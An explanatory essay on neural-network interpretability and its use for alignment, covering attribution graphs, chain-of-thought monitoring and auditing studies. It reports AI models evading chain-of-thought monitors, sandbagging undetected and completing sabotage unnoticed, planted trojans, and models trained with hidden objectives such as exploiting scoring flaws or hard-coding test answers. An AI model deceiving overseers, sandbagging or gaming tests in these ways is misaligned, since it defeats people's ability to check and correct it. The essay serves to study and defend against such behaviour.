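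Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it further to 27 nodes lowered the score to 0.58.

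The researchers then group the remaining features by hand. In a prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to different forms of the word "digital". Only the initial D matters for forming the acronym DAG, so the researchers combine the three into one item. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all their cases.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

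Addition is a good test case because the answers are easy to check and researchers can test every small sum. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted each feature's activation for every pair of numbers. A feature that responds whenever the first number ends in 6 appears as a set of parallel stripes. The plot shows the feature's response to every one of these sums, so researchers can tell apart two functions that have the same extremes but differ in between.

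The graph for 36 + 59 has several parallel paths. In one, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Others use the rough size of the two numbers to estimate an answer near 92. Together, the estimate and the last digit give 95.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is an entry in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs an intermediate step like this. Suppose a feature had to detect every sum equal to 5 directly from the two numbers. Its input before the threshold is a contribution g(x) from the first number plus a contribution h(y) from the second, plus a constant c. If it must respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both of these inputs must be positive:

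g(1) + h(4) + c > 0 and g(2) + h(3) + c > 0.

Adding them and rearranging the terms gives

(g(1) + h(3) + c) + (g(2) + h(4) + c) > 0.

So the input is also positive for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which means the feature responds to a sum of 4 or 6 too. No choice of weights lets a feature avoid this in a single step.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of a group's activations in the original model. Doing this to the features for "ends in 6" weakened the whole path for the last digit but left the path for the size of the answer mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right last digit for 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. The experiments support the separation into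 two kinds of path much more strongly than any explanation of what the model does when one path fails.

The small 18-layer model has the same structure, and Ameisen and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found language models combining rough estimates with exact last digits. This is better evidence for universality than *Zoom In* had, since the comparison covers several steps of a computation and not just single features. But it concerns one narrow task, for which there may be few good methods.

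Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, points to a related finding about reuse within one model. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

### How closely do the graphs follow the model?

A graph describes the corrected stand-in for the model, so it can be wrong about the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treated the connections as hypotheses and ran three kinds of general test in addition to the case studies. In the first, they removed features and found that a feature's influence in the graph predicted the effect on the output better than its activation or direct connections alone did. In the second, they tested pairs of features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect that removing the first had on the second.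 That is good enough to decide which experiments to run, but a particular connection could still easily be wrong.

The third test compared the effects of making the same change to the stand-in and to the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They then diverged further with each layer, especially in size. Short steps in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains. Larger sets of features predicted the MLPs' outputs better but made the effect sizes less accurate.

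Some of the graphs' simplicity may come from the method. In the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", transcoders trained separately on each layer show a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version has Copenhagen features only in the first layer, because one feature there can write to all the later layers. Its graph is easier to read, but the layer-by-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another. If that happens in the real model, the simpler graph leaves it out.

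Attention is a larger omission. The researchers freeze the attention patterns, so a graph can show that information about a word reached the end of the prompt but not why the model moved it there. In the acronym example, the graph shows the word "National" having almost no influence on the answer, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends. The interventions can't test this because they also freeze the attention patterns.

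The researchers chose not to measure a completeness score for the paper's simplified diagrams, because the diagrams deliberately leave out necessary but dull parts, such as the features that identify a prompt as arithmetic. Leaving these out makes sense for illustrating a mechanism, but a reader can't tell from the diagram how much of the answer it accounts for. The method also often fails to produce a clear explanation. In the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are presumably among those, so they show the method at its best.

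Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders make attribution graphs for models whose weights are public, along with a website for exploring the graphs. The announcement describes the graphs as only "partially" revealing a model's steps.

### What remains of the 2018 approach

Most of the parts of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* have a counterpart in an attribution graph:

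| GoogLeNet, 2018 | Language models, 2025 |
|---|---|
| An optimised picture for each unit | Text snippets and a written label for each feature |
| Activation times gradient, approximate across several layers | The same product, exact once the researchers freeze attention |
| A map of contributions over positions in the photograph | A separate node for each feature at each token |
| Groups found by factorising the activations | Groups made by hand |
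| An interface for following one decision | An interface for following one prediction |

Only the optimised picture is gone. It made the other parts readable by giving each item in the display a meaning, which text snippets can also do. The bigger change is that *Circuit Tracing* tests its account by intervening on the model in each of its case studies, whereas the 2018 article showed how a decision appeared to work.

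However, an attribution graph explains only one token of one prompt, so each new prompt needs its own graph. In this respect, attribution graphs are closer to the 2018 article than to *Zoom In*, where reading the weights into a curve detector explains the unit in general because those weights are the same for every photograph.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to identify connections between features that hold for all prompts, but interference makes this difficult. Millions of features share the same lists of numbers, so almost any two have some weight between them, even if they are never active together. In that case, the weight can be large without affecting what the model does. For a feature that favours the names of games, many of the largest weights led to features with no clear connection to games.

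They reduced the interference by weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together. More of the strongest connections made sense after this, but some of them had very small weights before the adjustment, so the ranking depended heavily on which features tend to occur together. Looking only at features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums worked better. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable, and they formed a general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. So for addition, there is an account of a language model's weights that resembles the one for curves in GoogLeNet, although it describes the features that stand in for the model's neurons rather than the neurons themselves.

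## Why would looking inside matter for alignment, and not only for debugging?

When Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball next to a grey whale, they exposed a fault that anyone building a classifier would want to fix. That is debugging, and it would justify a good deal of interpretability research on its own. The argument about alignment goes further, because it gives developers a reason to look inside a model that has never made a visible mistake. Most of its parts appear in a 2021 interview with Olah, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, and one can write it as a list of premises:

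1. Debugging starts from a failure that someone has seen.
2. Alignment must also deal with failures that nobody has seen, including some that may never appear in a test.
3. Two models can work differently inside and still behave alike on every test.
4. If two such models would behave differently elsewhere, their test results can't show which is which.
5. Evidence about their internals sometimes can.

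So passing every test isn't enough reason to trust a model, and looking inside it could provide some of the missing evidence.

Two models can agree on every test and still differ on inputs nobody tested. Suppose model A returns its input, x, and model B returns x − 2·max(0, x − 100). They give identical answers for every x up to 100, but at 150, A returns 150 and B returns 50. Testing only numbers up to 100 would never reveal the difference. Someone who read B's formula would see a neuron that switches on above 100 and know to try 101.

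Internal differences don't always matter, though. A third model might compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which looks different from A's formula but equals x for every number. We therefore can't treat an unexpected mechanism as a sign of misalignment until we have worked out what it does.

Olah's main worry in the interview is a model that does the right thing for the wrong reasons. Its underlying algorithm might aim to get a reward from people rather than to help them, and the two aims could produce the same behaviour for a long time. He also mentions language models that answer a question wrongly but get it right when it is reworded, which he takes as a small example of a system that has an ability but doesn't use it as its developers want.

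The claim that internal evidence can tell such models apart is the weakest step in the argument. It holds for model B because B's formula fits on one line. In a large network, it depends on methods with the faults described in earlier sections. Researchers usually label features by running the model on a set of inputs, so a label can fail outside that set, just as a test result can. An account of the weights, like the one for GoogLeNet's curve detectors, supports the argument better than an attribution graph for one prompt, but few such accounts exist.

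### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Testing provides evidence about how often a model fails, and we can calculate how much. A model that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes n independent, randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With n = 3,000, this probability is 5% when p is about 0.1%. So a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 such tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

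A failure rate of 0.1% may be too high. If people send the model ten million requests a day, it would fail 10,000 times a day. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the tests. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers never included, and the model fails on all of them. The overall failure rate could then be about 1.1%, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Olah points out that testing covers the cases in one's datasets and the cases one thought of, and he is most concerned about the ones nobody thought of.

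*Transparency and AGI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers two alternatives to looking inside. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make the model fail and train it on them, but they can't guarantee that the search finds every failure. In verification, they prove that the model behaves well on every input in a specified set, but specifying that set seems hard for a system that accepts almost anything. The essay concludes that developers need to understand something about the model's internal processing, but fairly concedes that this isn't proven, since there may be another alternative it failed to imagine.

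### When the model writes down its reasoning

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company Olah helped to found. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) argues that behaviour is especially poor evidence about deceit. It compares testing a model for deceit to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The way they answer might be informative, but nobody would rely on it. Developers also can't rule out a harmful mechanism by checking what they put in, because nobody designs the mechanisms that training produces.

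Amodei also wants interpretability to settle a dispute over the risk that models will deceive people to gain power. When he wrote the essay, he saw no solid evidence of such deception outside somewhat artificial experiments. Some people found the theoretical arguments for the risk convincing, and others found them laughable. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of conclusive evidence, because it might show a model planning something. But this evidence would persuade sceptics only if they already trusted the tools, and nobody should be reassured when unreliable tools find nothing wrong.

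His other reasons are less specific to alignment. He hopes developers could block jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) systematically instead of finding them one by one. Companies could also use models for decisions that the law requires them to explain, such as some mortgage decisions. Anthropic intends to profit from such uses, which is a reason to read the essay partly as a company's case for its own strategy.

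Many language models write out a chain of thought, working through a problem in text before answering, and a second model can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. This is easier than examining the model's activations and has been useful, but the chain of thought is itself part of the model's output and may not mention everything that led to the answer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that this evidence has become weaker. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes the model's system card, which describes tests with and without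 an incentive to evade monitoring.

OpenAI does not conclude that Astra is badly aligned. It found no sign of reasoning encoded in ordinary text, and its evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which people told the model to evade. Still, OpenAI says the results make it important to develop ways of auditing alignment beyond the chain of thought. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

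Some outside experts worry more about the precedent, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Looped transformers pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more work before writing anything. The experts fear that other companies will extend the technique until a model's reasoning is completely opaque to people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard. All this strengthens the case for evidence beyond outputs, but it doesn't show that tools for reading activations would catch what the monitors missed.

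### Auditing as a second chance

Well before models wrote out their reasoning, Olah had described how he hoped to use such tools. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) lists four uses, in what Hubinger says is Olah's order of importance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can.) Hubinger, an alignment researcher, wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah and warns that it is his own interpretation. Olah commented that the post was fairly accurate, but that much of what seemed new came from a wider community around the journal Distill, not from him alone.

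The most important use of looking inside a model is to audit it for unwanted properties before anyone relies on it. If developers find that it has learned something dangerous, they discard it and train another. Hubinger calls this a mulligan, the golf term for a free second shot.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training runs produce a flawed model, and the audit flags 90 of the flawed models and none of the sound ones. Developers who discard the flagged models keep 910, of which 10 are flawed. The risk that a model in use is flawed drops from 10% to about 1.1%, even though the audit is imperfect and nobody fully understands any of the models.

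Olah's team at OpenAI practised auditing models with a game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out what had changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The game fits the alignment case well because the auditor begins without a known failure. Hubinger adds the condition that the model must not be actively deceiving the tools.

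In the 2021 interview, Olah described how auditing could be worthwhile even if his larger ambitions failed. Ideally, people would understand everything in a powerful model. If they couldn't, they might understand one important part, such as whether the model is currently manipulating someone. Failing that, they might have some chance of catching some problems. Even an audit too weak to show that the final system is safe could show how common problems are in the models leading up to it. The case for looking inside therefore doesn't depend on complete understanding, though partial understanding would offer much less safety.

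### Designing models on purpose

The next use on Olah's list is deliberate design. Developers mostly improve models by trying changes and keeping those that raise a benchmark score. Olah would like them to understand why a model works and use that understanding to design the next one. He compares the current practice to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have only seen bridges built that way may not notice that anything is missing, but once they have seen a structural analysis, they will worry if the next bridge doesn't have one.

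Olah's own comments under Hubinger's post make this sound less promising. His team had found that GoogLeNet's neurons for three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggested adding neurons there to improve how the network handles shape. But other researchers had added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. He called the usual methods "formidable competitors". Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted the approach because inspecting a model, giving it feedback and inspecting it again seemed to him a very inefficient way to write a program.

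The idea has since returned under the name "intentional design". *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes examining what a model would learn from each piece of training data and choosing which parts to keep. Its example is a text containing simple maths written in pirate speak. Training on many such texts improves the model's maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate.

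To separate the two, Goodfire uses the directions d<sub>i</sub> and activations f<sub>i</sub> of a sparse autoencoder's features. If g(t) is the gradient at token t, each feature gets the score

score<sub>i</sub> = average over t of f<sub>i</sub>(t) · (d<sub>i</sub> · g(t)).

A large score means that training on this text strongly affects that feature. The labels then show which features relate to maths, which to pirates, and which to incidental patterns in the text, such as sentences that often start with "So".

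Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the network learns the style another way. It says that other algorithms avoid this by not working against the goal of training, and that the current ones can shape relatively simple behaviours.

A commenter in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* objects that choosing among the parts of a gradient only works if one knows and correctly interprets all of them. Otherwise, the training pressure moves into the parts nobody understands. Suppose a gradient has a strength of 2 along a maths direction, 1 along a pirate direction and 0.5 along a direction that the autoencoder missed. Removing the pirate part still leaves the missed part, which may also contain pirate style. Every autoencoder leaves some error, so the objection is hard to dismiss in principle. How much it matters in practice depends on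 how much of the unwanted behaviour can pass through that error. Experiments can measure this more easily for pirate style than for deceit.

### Rewarding the right process

Developers could also use interpretability to give a model feedback on how it reaches an answer, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (Distill, 2018) proposes this third use in the hope of training models to make the right decisions for the right reasons, even when bad reasons have not yet led to a bad decision. It also warns that training a model to look right in an interface could produce one that fools the people using the interface.

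Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tested a version of this at Goodfire. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, or false claims that a model presents as fact, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Their method relies on probes, small networks trained to read a particular property from a larger model's activations. It has four steps:

1. Gemma writes long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, marks the factual claims and checks them.
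2. One probe learns from these labels to find the claims, and another learns to estimate whether each claim is false.
3. When a claim looks false, Gemma decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Two further probes estimate whether a retraction or correction resolves the problem. Training rewards Gemma for high estimates, and for responses that are readable and on topic.

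The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while Gemma was writing it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and only 10 came from the trained model hallucinating less on its own. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the original Gemma already produced about 31% fewer hallucinations, so the 58% reduction reflects monitoring more than what training changed inside the model.

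Prasad and colleagues found no sign that Gemma had learned to evade the probes. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not just become vague. The reward probes also worked as well on its activations as on the original model's. However, Gemini both supplied the probes' labels and graded the results, so a consistent mistake by Gemini would be hard to detect. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

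The experiment also avoids the danger in a way that gives up part of the original idea. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma while it processes the new model's text. The new model can therefore raise its reward only by writing something different, not by rearranging its own activations. But this also means the reward gives no direct feedback on the process that produced the text.

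Researchers disagree about whether to pursue training that uses a model's internals. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Neel Nanda points out that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to permit this for outputs and forbid it for internals. Training usually follows the easiest path, so if correcting a false claim is easier than fooling a probe that detects it, the model will probably learn to correct the claim. He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because each new probe would push the model further towards activations that no probe can read.

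One critic replying to Nanda expects a model to learn quickly how to avoid triggering a probe, even if the probe supplies only a reward and no gradient. The critic fears that what the model learns could defeat other probes too. Nanda replies that ordinary reward models are already much like probes on a network's last layer, and that using them doesn't seem to have ruined interpretability. But he doesn't claim to know how easily a probe breaks, and would rather find out by experiment. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the critics' view of straightforward versions of the method but argues that people should still study it. It also argues that human brains do something similar, since just believing that a distant friend is happy can feel rewarding.

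Amodei objects that training on interpretability would spoil it as an independent check. He compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that researchers keep out of training so that they can measure real performance. In the earlier example, discarding the flagged models left 10 flawed ones among 910, or 1.1%. Suppose the developers instead train the 90 flagged models until the audit no longer flags them, and that half become sound while the other half learn to escape detection. All 1,000 models now pass the audit, but 55 of them, or 5.5%, are flawed. To do as well as discarding, this training would have to repair nearly all of the 90.

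Developers who discard a model have to train another, so they will be tempted to repair it instead. Even repeated audits leak information into training if developers adjust it after each one, though Amodei expects this to happen much more slowly. Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. This could work if the tools fail in different ways, but two tools that look for the same kind of direction in the same activations may well miss the same problems. Nanda adds that interpretability may not yet be good enough to serve as a test set, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector for language models.

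### Microscopes instead of agents

The last use on Olah's list, microscope AI, would change what people build. Instead of building an agent that acts in the world to achieve goals, people would train a model to predict data, study its internals to find out what it has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves. Hubinger gives the example of Google Translate. Most people want its translations, but someone using it as a microscope would want the knowledge of languages stored inside it. Olah says in his comments that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen strongly influenced the idea and that Nick Cammarata coined the term.

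People hope a microscope AI would be safe because they never ask it for advice. A system that answers questions needs some incentive to give useful answers, and it might learn to influence the person who reads them. A commenter called Gurkenglas wrote that a microscope instead builds an internal model of whatever people show it, and they extract that model by examining its insides. Olah endorsed this description. Others pointed out that someone still has to train the microscope, and that training a very capable predictor may not be safe either.

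Competition is a more practical obstacle, because a company whose system acts by itself will usually outpace one whose staff must first study a network and then decide what to do. Olah agreed that microscope AI was unlikely to compete, so he put more hope in other uses of interpretability. In 2021 he still found the idea beautiful, but called it harder to achieve than the alternatives.

Microscopes could be useful to science even if agents are more commercially successful. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year later, proposed Go as a test. Strong programs had changed how people play, but players had learned from the programs' moves and estimated chances of winning. As far as he knew, nobody had discovered anything new about Go by looking inside a program, though perhaps few had tried. Goodfire now cites research on DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero and on Alzheimer's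 disease as examples of learning from a model's internals.

Most recent attempts use sparse autoencoders, because these don't require researchers to specify in advance what to look for. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests them on a standard image benchmark and then in an ecology case study. *Genome-Factory* (2025) applies them to DNA models and checks whether the learned features predict measurable properties, such as the presence of a known sequence pattern. The paper describes this as a first step, not a validated tool for biological discovery.

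*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. It reports that autoencoders tend to do worse than probes trained on labelled examples. But a probe can only find what someone has already labelled, so it is less suitable for discovery. The paper also finds that features which recur in separately trained autoencoders are easier to interpret. Concentrating on these made the search about 4.4 times more efficient, but it missed almost half of the interpretable features.

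*From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls the record so far one of "mixed successes" and gives a reason to expect this. Interpretability explains the model, and the model may predict well without having learned how the world works. For instance, a network could predict a disease from the type of scanner a hospital uses for its sickest patients. A perfect account of that network would reveal nothing about the disease. Scientists therefore have to treat what they find in a model as a hypothesis and test it on the world, just as a researcher has to test the label on a unit.

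### Does better understanding also speed up AI?

If interpretability helps people build better models, it may also bring dangerous ones sooner. Hubinger reports that Olah accepted this downside but thought the benefits were larger. He argued that if design based on understanding can't beat automated trial and error, interpretability hardly speeds up progress, and auditing remains useful. If such design can beat it, progress speeds up, but developers also switch to methods that involve understanding what they build, which should help alignment.

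Understanding might instead speed up progress a little without changing how anyone works. One commenter, Raemon, suggested that opaque methods might never reach general intelligence, while partial understanding might let people build systems that are capable but not reliable enough to align. Hubinger thought this unlikely because evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search. Rohin Shah, another commenter, gave more weight to the direct effect that people who understand a system are more likely to build one that does what they want.

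Steven Byrnes suggested separating two kinds of understanding. He thought that knowing what a particular trained model has learned is very good for safety, whereas knowing why one architecture or training method works better than another mostly improves capabilities. Olah replied that the first may lead to the second. Researchers learn little from a typical experiment beyond whether a model's error went up or down, and they could learn far more about what to change by understanding its internals. He had also asked respected researchers what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all of them wanted to learn from it how to improve their models. So the field would probably grow fastest once it began to help capabilities.

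In 2019 Olah thought interpretability was some way from speeding up progress, and said he would be more cautious if it were already doing so. That point now seems closer. Goodfire presents alignment and learning from less data as the two main benefits of intentional design. Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards from their probes cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, and that getting them from Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Cheap rewards for honesty are good for alignment, but the same method could make it cheaper to train many other abilities.

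## Has looking inside found faults that testing missed?

The argument for auditing depends on the empirical claim that people who examine a model's internals will find faults they would otherwise have missed. This is hard to check on an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. In the auditing game that Hubinger describes, a colleague plants the fault, so researchers know the answer and can count how often auditors find it. Olah's team wanted tools that would catch problems reliably, so that they wouldn't have to "get lucky". They hoped that success in finding a colleague's hidden change would carry over to alignment problems.

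The game is a clean test of interpretability tools because the auditor isn't allowed to see the network's errors, but a real auditor can also run the model. If a tool finds eight of ten planted faults and an afternoon of ordinary testing finds nine, the tool is worth having only if its eight include the one that testing missed.

### Twelve planted faults in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, each a fault that produces a particular wrong label whenever a trigger appears in the image. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that changed the label to "bullfrog". Four were visual styles. For example, any photograph repainted in the texture of elephant skin was labelled "ice cream". The other four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a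 fork, which changed the label to "cicada".

The researchers planted a patch by pasting it into one in 3,000 training photographs, changing the labels of those photographs, and training the network for two more passes through the data. Afterwards the patches and styles produced the wrong label 82% to 100% of the time, and the natural objects 31% to 43% of the time. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

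They then tried to recover the triggers with nine methods that generate or select images. Four were versions of feature visualisation. Two used the wave variables from the 2017 recipe, and two used a small network that produces the picture. In each pair, one version drew the output unit for the wrong label and the other drew the ten hidden units that raised that output most. The other five methods came mostly from research on attacking networks. They look for something that changes the label when added to a photograph.

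A thousand people took part in the test. Each saw the pictures from one method, or from all nine together, and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method got people above 50% on average, and no method revealed the style triggers. The 2017 recipe showed no convincing sign of success. The best methods were two that use an image generator to make adversarial patches, one that searches for natural images with a similar effect, and one that draws the output unit with the small network.

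Pictures of hidden units helped less than pictures of the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through several neurons at once, and that drawing ten neurons adds many pictures unrelated to the trigger. This difference matters more here than the low scores, because the adversarial patches use the network's gradients but don't require anyone to work out what any hidden unit does.

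Ordinary testing can't find the smiley emoji unless somebody thinks of including one, but it could find the forks. If forks are as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs as in the training set, where the researchers relabelled about one photograph in 1,500, about 33 validation photographs contain one. The network would label around ten of those as cicadas. The set has only 50 real cicadas, so someone who looked through everything labelled "cicada" would probably notice the forks.

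The researchers also tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking where the patch was, even though the images already showed the fault.

It's hard to say how these results would transfer to a real audit. Networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. A real auditor also has no list of eight options. But the participants couldn't test a guess by pasting a fork into a photograph, as a researcher would.

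### Watermark detectors that nobody planted

Feature visualisation has also turned up unwanted features in ordinary networks. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) makes several pictures for every unit in a layer and feeds them back into the network. Two units count as similar if each responds strongly to the other's pictures. An algorithm then flags the units least similar to their neighbours, on the theory that a unit that has learned something irrelevant to the task will stand out.

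In ResNet-18, a widely used ImageNet classifier, the pictures for one flagged unit looked like Chinese characters. ImageNet has no category for writing, but some of its photographs carry Chinese watermarks. To check whether the unit responded to Chinese characters, the researchers added random ones to copies of ordinary images. When one image with added characters and one without were picked at random, the unit responded more strongly to the one with characters 94% of the time.

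They found similar detectors in two other networks, one of which, DenseNet-121, also had a unit for Latin letters. They then retrained all of DenseNet's weights on chest X-rays. The Latin-letter unit still detected text almost as well, with its score falling from 84% to 81%. Text detection in an X-ray network is a reasonable concern because earlier research had found unwanted markers influencing a pneumonia classifier. But the result doesn't show that the retrained network uses the unit to make a diagnosis.

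This is good evidence that the pictures can lead a researcher to a real flaw, but I am less confident that the researcher needs them if the photographs are available.

Other researchers had already reported that ImageNet networks associate Chinese watermarks with the category "carton". Bykov and colleagues noticed that the ResNet-18 outputs for "broom" and "safe" respond to some of the same photographs, all of which have watermarks. They needed only a collection of photographs and the network's outputs to find this. In a controlled test, where the outliers were units for handwritten digits, their method worked about as well with photographs as with generated pictures. Generated pictures are therefore most useful to someone who has the network but not its training data.

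The method also flags many harmless units, so someone has to look through everything it flags. In CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, the strongest outlier detects white backgrounds, and most of the others seem to detect rare but legitimate things. The method flagged DenseNet's Latin-letter unit only after the researchers raised the number of flagged units from 10 to 35.

### Hidden objectives in language models

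Later games with language models build on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

That result shows that auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but not that they need access to the model's internals to do it. The same study introduced a technique that doesn't use activations, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal something in its replies may still reveal it when writing as the user.

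A team of people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, gives the job to a language model that can chat with the target, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one example, the tools led this agent to guess that the target recommends bottled water too often, and a further check confirmed it. The example doesn't show whether the agent would have made the same guess from conversation alone.

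Sheshadri and colleagues measured this on a much larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it, and then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods.

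The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always talk to the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. An attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, none of which reads activations, raised this to between 52% and 58%. With each of these tools, a second language model writes many different prompts, and the auditor reads the target's outputs. The best one gives the target plain text to continue, without the usual chat format.

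Tools that read or alter activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

One of the behaviours, scepticism towards laws that regulate AI, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. These are the results for the version trained with documents and the weaker training against confession:

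| Tool added to conversation | Uses activations? | Successes in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | 8 |
| Activation oracle | Yes | 14 |
| Many generated openings for the target's reply | No | 15 |
| Many generated texts for the target to continue | No | 15 |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The last two rows show that better prompting would have worked at least as well as the sparse autoencoder. Someone who compared the autoencoder only with plain conversation would miss this and conclude that looking inside had made the difference.

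Part of the trouble is that the auditor didn't always know how to use the evidence. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might do better with the same features, but it might also do better with the prompting tools, so we can't tell which approach would gain more.

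The benchmark's scoring is lenient in two ways. An auditor succeeds if any one of ten guesses is right, and every model in the benchmark has a fault, so there is no penalty for wrongly suspecting a sound model.

### Models that hide their abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) asked a blue team to work out which of five models were sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. Sandbagging could make a dangerous model look safe. A red team prepared the models so that two scored worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, while the other three were innocent. The researchers could use the password to prove that the ability was still there, but the blue team didn't know the password.

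In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that weren't sandbagging. In the second phase it could also train the models, and it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, though five models are too few to estimate the success rate well.

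A linear probe is among the cheapest ways of reading activations. If x is the list of a layer's activations, the probe computes

score = w · x + b,

and raises an alarm when the score is high. The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. Like a feature of a sparse autoencoder, w is a direction, but the researchers decide beforehand what it should detect.

The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests, and Taylor and colleagues judge them significantly more effective than reading transcripts or changing prompts. So in this case the activations contained evidence that the conversations lacked. But the probes also gave false positives on models that were not sandbagging but that the red team had given unusual behaviours. The blue team found the scores hard to calibrate and didn't know which to trust.

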